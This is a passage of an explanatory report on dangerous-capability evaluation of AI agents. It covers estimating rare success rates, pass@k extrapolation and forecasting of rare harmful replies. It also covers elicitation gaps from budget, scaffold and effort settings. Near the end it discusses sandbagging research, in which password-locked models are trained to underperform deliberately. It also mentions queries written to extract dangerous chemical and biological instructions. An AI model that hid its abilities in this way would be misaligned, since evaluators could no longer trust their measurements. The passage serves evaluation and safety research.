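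The argument is weaker against Phuong's plan to follow one task over time, because the number of trivial steps may stay about the same. A falling bit count could then indicate real progress. But even an agent that never fails would need one bit per step, and an agent that works in many small steps would seem to need more help than one that does the same work in a few large ones. Evaluators also wouldn't know which bit count corresponds to, say, a 10% success rate.

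### The estimates on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried expert best-of-N on the ten tasks they had used to test the milestone method, with three guided runs per task. The estimated success rates averaged 3%, but full runs succeeded 46% of the time under strict grading and 58% under outcome grading. The 58% figure is the fairer comparison, because the researchers also judged the guided runs by their final answers.

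All ten estimates were too low under either kind of grading, and they were also in the wrong order. Agents completed freon_volume 91% of the time, compared with an estimate of 0.2%, and agent_script 3% of the time, compared with an estimate of 0.8%. Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the outcome-graded rates is about 0.07, which is almost none.

The clearest case is double_then_double, in which the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. Agents succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. If the expert accepted the first action at each of eight steps, the estimate would be 1/2⁸, or 1/256, which is also 0.4%. The agent therefore probably needed no help, and the entire error came from counting at least one bit per step, although this is an inference because Højmark and colleagues report only the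 final estimate. An agent that used all 30 allowed messages would get an estimate below one in a billion, even if the expert accepted the first action every time.

The averages would have been even lower if they had included failed guided runs. The researchers left those runs out because a success probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits. Importance sampling would include them and count each as zero.

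Leaving out failures matters more on hard tasks. If 1% of an agent's actions at some step are useful, ten samples contain a useful one less than 10% of the time. If the samples are listed in random order, averaging over only the runs in which the expert finds a useful action gives the step a weight of about 9%, when the correct weight is 1%. So expert best-of-N may not always underestimate the success rate. It did on ten tasks that were mostly manageable for agents, but dangerous tasks may be very different.

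### Counting every useful action

The same researchers proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the sampled messages make progress, then continues from the best one. If three of ten make progress, the step's estimated success rate is 30%, and the evaluators multiply the rates for all the steps in the run. They keep duplicates in the sample because a message that appears four times is one the agent sends often.

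This removes the minimum penalty for easy steps. The calculation uses a very weak prior, which adds only one fiftieth of a success and one fiftieth of a failure to the counts. A step at which all ten messages make progress therefore gets an estimated success rate of 99.8%, and eight such steps give 98.4%, the same as the estimate for double_then_double. With the milestone method's uniform prior, the same eight steps would give 50%.

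| Task | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 1% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| debugging_program | 30% | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| marathon_pace | 20% | 25% | <0.05% | 8.2% |
| collatz_sequence | 72% | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| secret_santa | 38% | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| scavenger_hunt | 46% | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
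| food_sales | 73% | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| fibonacci_square | 27% | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| freon_volume | 58% | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| double_then_double | 96% | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Mean | 46% | 58% | 3% | 41% |

The Expert Completion Ratio did far better. Its estimates average 41%, and their rank correlation with the outcome-graded rates is about 0.77. But that average is 18 points below the outcome-graded average, and individual estimates can be badly wrong, as the one for freon_volume is. Each estimate comes from only three runs, and only one task, agent_script, has a low success rate.

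The method depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that a message the expert doesn't count as progress can never lead to success. In practice, agents often recover from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong action into runs and let the agents continue. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake, a navigation puzzle, and 38.5% of the time on a coding benchmark. Before this training, the same model succeeded 38.6% and 22.9% of the time. The model was small, and an inserted error may differ from an action that an expert would reject, but a success rate of zero after a mistake is clearly too low. The underestimate probably grows as agents get better at correcting themselves.

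The other assumption is that all useful messages lead to equally good positions. Suppose five of ten first messages make progress. After the best of them, half of the agent's next messages finish the task, but after each of the other four, only a tenth do. The expert continues from the best one, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, while the true rate is 9%. This error makes the estimate too high and ignoring recovery makes it too low, so the two may partly cancel, but an evaluator can't count on that in a new task.

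### Letting the runs decide

Evaluators could avoid both assumptions by continuing the task from several of the agent's actions and seeing which ones succeed. Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physics, to do this. Liu, Didier and colleagues have since built a version for single replies (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026).

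The program starts many replies at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. At set points, it groups the unfinished replies by how promising they look. It copies replies in sparse groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts their shares so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the combined share of the replies in which the rare event occurred.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the program groups the replies, though bad grouping makes it noisier. They tested the method on a small model that, given a particular opening, writes a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. To match the precision of plain sampling, the method needed about half as many samples with the two best groupings and more than five times as many with random grouping.

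In principle, an expert could do the grouping for an agent task. Their judgement would then affect only the precision of the estimate, whereas in expert best-of-N and the Expert Completion Ratio it affects the estimate itself. However, evaluators would have to copy the agent's whole environment, including its files and running programs, every time they split a run. The method halved the sample size for short stories, but it may not do so for tasks with hundreds of steps.

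### The probability of a human's solution

If expert guidance also fails, Phuong and colleagues use the golden solution, a correct solution written by a human. They calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly that text, including the written reasoning, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that models generate one at a time.

This gives a lower bound on the success rate, because it covers only one of a vast number of possible solutions, but the bound is usually too low to be useful. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a 90% probability, the product is about 10⁻²³, even though the model would probably choose the right token at each step. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents' own successful runs, where every action can be plausible even though the complete run is extremely improbable.

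### Rare abilities and sticking points

Expert best-of-N is still useful for showing that an agent has an ability. The expert only chooses among the agent's proposed actions, so every action in a successful guided run comes from the agent. If an agent fails ten unguided attempts but succeeds with this help, its chance of succeeding unguided is low but not zero, which the ten failures alone couldn't establish.

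The expert's choices also show where an agent gets stuck. Suppose the agent's first action is good enough at nine steps, but at the tenth the expert has to go down to position 9. Evaluators can then sample the tenth step hundreds of times to measure how often the agent gets it right, or check whether a newer model still has trouble there. They should repeat the exercise with a second expert, because a step may be hard only on the route the first expert had in mind.

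## What do a few failed tests say about rare successes and many attempts?

All these methods estimate the chance that an agent succeeds in a single attempt, but a user whose agent fails can often try again. The attempt budget is the number of attempts a deployed agent or its user can make. It is often far larger than the number of test runs, so an evaluator who has seen an agent fail ten times may have to judge what would happen in a thousand attempts.

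Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. In the login example, the security evaluator cares about pass@k because an attacker may need only one success, while the website owner cares more about pass^k because every repair has to work.

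### The tasks behind an average

Evaluators average each measure over a set of tasks. The result depends on how success rates vary from task to task, as well as on their average.

| Set of tasks | Average success rate | Pass@10 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell these two sets apart, since about half the runs succeed in both. Milletarì and Kundu separate variation between tasks from luck within a task. If an evaluator draws M tasks from a wider population and runs each N times, the variance of the average score is (τ² + w/N)/M, where τ² is the variance of success rates between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run on a task with success rate p.

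Results in the first set vary only between runs of the same task, while results in the second vary only between tasks. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the typical error is 5 percentage points in both sets. Running each task ten times would cut the error to 1.6 points in the first set but leave it at 5 points in the second, where only adding more tasks would reduce it.

In some real task sets, an agent's chance of success varies widely from task to task. In Nguyen's eight runs, an unchanged coding agent solved 35% of tasks at least once (pass@8) and 8% every time (pass^8). Nguyen puts the success rate of a small model like this at about one task in five. If every task had a 20% success rate, pass@8 would be 83% and pass^8 practically zero.

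### More attempts than anyone ran

An evaluator who runs a task n times can get an unbiased estimate of pass@k by calculating the probability that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures, then subtracting it from 1. If two of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this works only when k is no larger than n. For larger k, evaluators have to extrapolate.

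*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that running more tasks doesn't generally make up for having few runs per task. If a task's chance of success on each attempt is p, its pass@2 is 2p − p², so average pass@2 over many tasks depends on the averages of p and p². Average pass@k likewise depends on the averages of every power of p up to pᵏ. But n runs per task are only enough to estimate those averages up to pⁿ, however many tasks there are. Two populations of tasks can therefore give identical test results but have very different success rates over more than n attempts.

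Singh and Singh examined how much this matters in practice, using public data in which two Llama 3 models attempted maths and programming problems 10,000 times each. They calculated what an evaluator could conclude about the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given only 16 or 64 runs per problem but an unlimited supply of similar problems.

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 runs each | Range compatible with 64 runs each |
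|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

In the second row, the top of the 16-run range is about 2,600 times the bottom. The ranges for 64 runs understate the uncertainty because they leave out the noise from having a limited number of problems. With 16 runs on each of the 128 problems in the first row, a simple 95% interval that allows for this noise would typically extend from almost zero to 42%.

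That simple interval uses only the share of tasks on which every run failed. If that share is q after n runs, the share still unsolved after k runs is between q^(k/n) and q. In Nguyen's test, q was 65% after eight runs, so between 1.3% and 65% of the tasks could remain unsolved after 80 runs, before allowing for sampling noise. Knowing only that a task failed eight times is therefore little help in predicting whether it would be solved by the eightieth attempt. Using the full set of results would narrow the range.

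Evaluators can get a single estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. Singh and Singh tried a common choice, the beta distribution, on the 64-run data. The forecast failure rate was between 6% and 43% too high on three of the four sets and about 200 times too low on GSM8K. One of the 127 GSM8K problems accounted for almost all the failures. The model solved that problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not account for the hard one.

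### What a failure erases

Pass@k assumes that every attempt starts fresh, but a second attempt often begins where the first one ended. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, models this for a chain of milestones, where each attempt is one try at the next milestone. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. Checkpoints are an intermediate case, in which an agent that fails loses only the progress it made since the last checkpoint.

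Real tasks differ in how much progress remains after a failed attempt. An agent that fails to create a Bitcoin wallet still has the software it downloaded. An intruder who sets off an alarm may have to start again because the company has changed every password.

Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent passes each with probability 5%, and it can make 100 attempts. Under full reset, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of that from any given start is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. 100 attempts allow a little over 90 starts, so the agent finishes the task about 0.06% of the time. Under full retention, any four successes are enough, and the agent finishes about 74% of the time.

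| Attempts | Every failure resets the task | Progress saved at the halfway point | All progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 2.3% | 74% |

While success is still rare, the risk under full reset grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Under full retention with four milestones, it grows roughly with the fourth power of that number, so doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by up to 16. A single checkpoint halfway through makes the risk after 100 attempts about 40 times higher than under full reset.

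### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper", and each model failed all ten unguided runs at all four milestones. They reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete run succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same results to ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

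Ten failures at one milestone are consistent with a success rate of up to 31%. But the four rates can't all be that high, because forty failures in a row would then be extremely unlikely. If the rates are equal, the highest plausible rate p solves (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 2.5%, so p is 8.8%. At that rate, an agent passes four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

The number of attempts the researchers could certify depends on the reset rule. Under full reset, they could certify a risk of at most 1% for up to 185 attempts. (A formula that can be worked out by hand gives 169, and reaching 185 required a computer search.) Under full retention, where the agent keeps all its progress between attempts, they could certify the same risk for only 10. An agent that passed each milestone 8.8% of the time and kept all its progress would almost certainly finish the task within 185 attempts.

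The reset rule also determines how many tests evaluators need. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, they would need about 1,200 tests, all failures, under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. When a task has checkpoints, evaluators can test most efficiently by concentrating on the longest stretches between them. An agent will almost certainly get through a short stretch given enough attempts, so failed tests there provide little reassurance.

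### Conditions the tests can't check

Like the milestone method, these certificates assume that the agent can't skip milestones or reach the goal by another route. They also require every attempt to count against the budget and every failure to erase at least as much progress as the reset rule specifies.

The certificates also depend on a strict form of the transport assumption. Whenever the agent reaches a milestone in deployment, its chance of success must be no higher than the rate evaluators measured from a prepared state at that milestone, whatever has happened before. The agent may adapt, remember earlier attempts and take advice from its user, as long as none of this raises its chance above the measured rate. This is a strong assumption for an agent that has just seen why its last attempt failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests don't check it. Evaluators could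 check part of it by letting the agent continue after its own failures and seeing whether its success rate rises.

The assumption fails when the same cause decides whether several steps succeed, even if every measured average is correct. Suppose an attack works only against companies that haven't updated a certain program, and 5% of companies haven't. Every step succeeds against those companies and fails against the rest. An evaluator who tests each of two milestones on randomly chosen companies will measure 5% at both. The model predicts that an agent with two attempts, keeping its progress, will finish 0.25% of the time. The true figure is 5%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. With four milestones and four attempts, the prediction would be about 8,000 times too low.

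A record with no successes is much weaker evidence unless such causes are excluded. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo, who study software reliability, that allows for any dependence between the parts of a system. Applied to this record, the result means that forty failed milestone runs are no stronger evidence than forty failed runs of the whole task. The upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one run would then be about 9%, compared with 1 in 16,600 under the model.

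### Why engineers can estimate one in a million

Engineers often need the probability of an event too rare to simulate directly, such as a load heavy enough to break a bridge. One standard method is subset simulation, which places the rare event inside a series of larger and more common events and multiplies the conditional probabilities (*Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement*, 2022). *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to multilevel splitting, an older technique for processes that unfold over time. Like weighted ensemble sampling, splitting copies the most promising simulations and continues from the copies.

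Suppose a load above 100 tonnes breaks a bridge and occurs once in a million simulations. An engineer first chooses a lower threshold that a tenth of the simulated loads exceed, then generates new loads above that threshold and finds a higher one that a tenth of the new loads exceed. Six such steps reach 100 tonnes, since a tenth multiplied by itself six times is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, the typical error is about 23% of the true probability. Direct simulation would need around 18 million samples for the same precision.

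The milestone method follows the same logic, but agent tasks lack three things that make the engineering method reliable. The first is a numerical score for how close any state is to the rare event. If the rare event is a load of 100 tonnes, a load of 70 is closer to it than a load of 50, so an engineer can lower a threshold that no simulation passes. But when an agent fails a milestone in every run, there is usually no easier version that a tenth of the runs would pass.

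Any load above 100 tonnes is also above 70, but an agent that solves a harder task may still fail an easier one. Splitting also continues from states the simulation reached by itself, in the right proportions, whereas milestone tests of the hardest tasks have to start from human-written solutions.

These problems are smaller for single replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a form of multilevel splitting to estimate the probability of individual rare outputs.

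### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Users also send deployed agents requests that nobody tested. If users send 10,000 different queries and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%. A few unusual queries may also be much riskier than anything in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a method for forecasting how risky the worst queries will be.

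The researchers start with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows the behavior in question. This probability is informative even when no harmful reply has appeared. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

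For example, suppose the test set has 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 scores above −2.6, and one in 1,000 scores above −2.1. The score threshold then rises by 0.5 each time the fraction of queries above it falls tenfold.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 | −2.1 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.1 | 5% |

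The main test used queries that another model had written to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

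But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. So the method was usually informative but sometimes failed badly, and it gave no estimate of its uncertainty.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single calculation. Angell and colleagues point out that this is only a proxy for the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

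All the queries in each test came from the same source, and the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Real deployments can be millions of times larger, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

A later test gave worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among another 2,050.

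They identify two assumptions that can fail. One is that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, and the other is that the test set includes the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. In one of their constructed tests, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No analysis of the other prompts could show how well the attacks worked.

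The forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a simple correction won't work. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast other properties, such as the length or toxicity of replies, most of the forecasts were too high on average. For a small Qwen model and a similar offensive-word measure, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. One possible reason is that some scores have a maximum, but the line used to forecast them continues past it.

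Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits. In a game where users try to extract a password, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. But neither they nor Jones and colleagues tested the method on language-model agents doing complete multi-step tasks. To use it there, an evaluator would first need an elicitation probability for each task. If the agent rarely succeeds, measuring even one could take thousands of full runs.

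## Does the test bring out as much as real users will?

Even thousands of full runs only measure what an agent does under the evaluators' conditions. Users with more money, a better scaffold or more patience may get more out of the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation brought out and what such users could bring out. When this gap is large, the deployment link fails because the test success rate is lower than the rate these users could achieve. The test rate can also be too high, since many people will use an agent less carefully than a professional tester would.

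### One score is one point on a curve

In a July 2026 note on metrics, METR treats an agent's score as a function s(x), where x is the amount of money, time or tokens used. A benchmark result usually gives s at a single value of x. That score is good enough for most purposes if the curve is flat by that point, but if the curve is still rising, the score depends heavily on where the evaluators stopped.

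Suppose agent A repairs 30% of website faults whatever its token budget. Agent B repairs 20% with one million tokens and gains 10 percentage points each time its budget grows tenfold. A scores higher at one million tokens, they tie at 10 million, and B scores 10 points higher at 100 million.

Growth like agent B's is called log-linear. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Folkerts and colleagues in which hacking agents improved this way as token use grew by orders of magnitude. METR cites an older example, the code-writing system AlphaCode, whose success rate rose from close to 0% on its first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Between 1,000 and a million retries, each tenfold increase added an average of about 5 points. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so log-linear growth must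 eventually slow, but the measurements don't show at what point.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately limit how many tokens an agent can use. METR cites a recent analysis in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because agents succeeded too often without it. The cap makes sense for comparing models, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But the capped success rates underestimate how often agents will succeed for users who can pay for more tokens.

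### How much do larger budgets add?

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the institute measured these curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with token limits well above the usual ones. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the model summarized the earlier parts and continued. Agents could submit any number of answers, and a run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

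The last column below, which is not in the paper, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget that produced it.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
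| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench probably has more to gain beyond its usual budget than McFadyen and colleagues conclude. They find little left to gain on either of the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its budget grew by only a third. The implied slope, though rough, is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

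On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget hundreds of times larger barely raised the score, so a single score at the usual budget understates performance very little, at least with this scaffold.

The averages hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. On most of the benchmarks, newer models solved more of the hard tasks, and more consistently, but they didn't always need fewer tokens. A fixed budget may therefore most understate the abilities of the newest models, which evaluators know least about.

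A determined user could probably achieve larger gains than these, because the researchers used one simple scaffold and didn't tune it to each benchmark. The FrontierMath result uses only twelve tasks, so solving one more task in every run would raise the score by more than 8 points.

### One long run or ten short ones?

A user with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long attempt or ten short ones. METR describes a measure that helps with this choice, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If a million tokens cost $1, the cost per success for agent B is $5 with short attempts ($1 divided by 20%) and $33 with long ones.

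On those figures the short attempts are clearly the better buy, unless agent B fails on the same faults every time.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs at the same total cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long run succeeded 42% of the time, and at least one of the ten shorter runs succeeded 61% of the time. On FrontierMath, the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%, though the three newest models other than Claude Opus 4.5 did better with one long run. The better way to divide the budget therefore depends on the task, and an evaluator who tries only one way can miss a large part of what the model can do.

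Success in at least one of ten runs is useful only to someone who can recognize the successful run. An intruder usually knows when an attack has worked, and a programmer may have tests to run. A person who asks for medical advice ten times gets ten answers with no indication of which is best. METR quotes research which found that common ways of choosing among samples stop improving after several hundred samples when there is no automatic check.

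Feedback during a run matters for the same reason. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent resubmit raised success by 25 points in those runs, but by 9 points when the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. Real users who ask such questions don't know the answers, so they can't give that feedback.

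Scoring was generous even in the runs without feedback, because a correct answer counted even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. Grading only the first or last answer, which is arguably closer to real use, lowered success on most benchmarks. Success fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### The scaffold can matter more than the budget

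Suppose a benchmark's organizers run the same model under two scaffolds. It scores 60% with their standard scaffold and 95% with one that uses the model developer's features for managing context, the text the model can read as it works.

The 60% score is fairer for comparing models, because the standard scaffold doesn't depend on the company that made the model. But the 95% score better reflects what a user with the developer's features could get from the model on these tasks. Someone who saw only the standard result would underestimate this by 35 points.

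Real differences can be even larger, and no scaffold is best in every case. *When Agents Fail* ran the model MiniMax M3 under four general-purpose scaffolds, with four attempts at each task.

| Scaffold | LOCA-Bench (long planning tasks) | SWE-bench-45 (software faults) | AgentSkillOS (choosing and using skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 87.0 | 30.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepAgents | 24.0 | 31.1 | 80.1 |
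| OpenCode | 21.0 | 62.8 | 93.5 |
| Pi CLI | 12.7 | 52.2 | 85.4 |

Codex CLI is far ahead on the planning benchmark and last on the other two. An evaluator who tested planning only with Pi CLI would have reported a 13% success rate, while a user using Codex CLI would have got 87%. Someone who chose a scaffold for planning by its record on software faults would have picked OpenCode and got 21%.

To find out why scores differ, the researchers recorded whether each run ended normally and left a result that the grader could read. On AgentSkillOS, only a little over a third of Codex CLI's runs with MiniMax M3 did so, but those runs scored about 95 on average. Most of the lost score therefore came from the other runs. The successful runs may have scored higher partly because easier tasks are more likely to finish. Still, a user who got more runs to finish and leave a readable result might get a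 much better agent without changing the model.

But a normal finish doesn't prove that the scaffold is working well. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 finished every run normally under Codex CLI and scored 12. Under OpenCode, it finished only 88% of runs normally and scored 70. Evaluators who checked only for crashes would have blamed the model for the score of 12.

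Scaffolds also suit some companies' models better than others. In tests of web-browsing agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on software faults and 9 of 12 on reproducing scientific results. Testing every model with the same scaffold makes the comparison easier to run, but it brings out more of some models' ability than others'.

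### Can more effort make an agent worse?

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before they reply or act. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so the highest setting may not give the best result.

That is weak evidence that effort does harm. If the setting made no difference, 21 or more such results out of 36 would still occur by chance about one time in five, and more often once ties are included. The high setting also gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while McFadyen and colleagues later allowed 16,000 for each reply.

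Newer models mostly score higher in tests when they use more reasoning effort. In *OccuBench* (2026), which simulates professional tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less, from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), where agents build statistical models, more effort used more tokens but improved only some measures of quality.

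*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. In one comparison, there was a net gain of 16 tasks despite such losses.

Some of those losses are surely luck. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 24% of the time. Evaluators would have to repeat each task several times at each setting to separate luck from harm caused by the higher setting.

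A high effort setting can help an agent with a large token budget but hurt one with a small budget, because an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more samples reliably helped. According to that study, longer reasoning stops helping once the agent has too much text to keep track of, and agents can't reliably tell which of their samples is right.

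To find an agent's best performance, evaluators have to try several combinations of settings on practice tasks, because they can't find it by turning every setting to maximum. They then have to measure the chosen combination on fresh tasks so that the selection doesn't inflate the score.

### Testing the elicitation itself

When evaluators try hard to improve an agent and its score stops rising, they may have reached the model's limit or only the limit of their own methods. They can't tell which from the score alone. To find out, they can try their methods on a model whose true ability they already know.

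To test an elicitation method, some researchers train a model to perform well below its measured ability, then see how much of that ability the method recovers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems but solves only 20% after this training. If the method raises the score to 50%, it has recovered 30 of the 40 missing percentage points, or three quarters, leaving an elicitation gap of 10 points.

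Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, ran experiments of this kind on tasks such as programming and maths. They considered prompting unreliable and focused on fine-tuning (training the model a little further). A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover most of the missing ability. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many they used. When they had no good demonstrations but could recognize good answers, rewarding those answers still often worked.

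The results are encouraging for tasks that people can demonstrate well. They are less reassuring when a model is better at the task than the people writing the demonstrations, which is increasingly common in 2026. Fine-tuning on demonstrations also doesn't measure what an agent would gain from better tools or a better scaffold, which can be a great deal.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a practice model's ability is easy to elicit, success on that model is not evidence that the elicitation method is strong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise warns that its models, which were trained to underperform deliberately, may be easier to elicit than a model that does so without being trained to. A method that fails on practice models is therefore clearly inadequate, but one that succeeds could still fail on a real case.

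### How hard should evaluators try?

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the same token limit can cause two different errors, depending on what evaluators want to estimate. A limit that stops a model early gives a wrong measurement of what the model can do in general. It still gives a correct measurement of how that particular setup performs, but the result may not apply to users with other token limits.

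The owner of the website with the faulty login wants a forecast of ordinary use. Evaluators should report the success rate with the scaffold, budget and effort setting the owner will pay for, and judge the answer the agent hands over. A rate measured after heavy elicitation would mislead the owner. If specialists spend a month raising the agent's success rate from 60% to 80%, an owner who installs it with the standard settings will still get 60%.

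A security evaluator worries about the most capable user, so maximal elicitation makes more sense. Even then, the result shows only that the model can do at least this well, because someone may still find a better scaffold or spend more. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

One objection to maximal elicitation is that it can overstate what real attackers could do. Few criminals can spend as much as a government laboratory, and some can't check whether each step has worked. But prices fall and scaffolds become more widely available, so a result that costs $10,000 to reproduce today may soon cost much less. Reporting the full curve of success rate against budget resolves part of this disagreement, because readers can look up the rate at the budget they think an attacker would have, though it doesn't show which scaffold the attacker would use.

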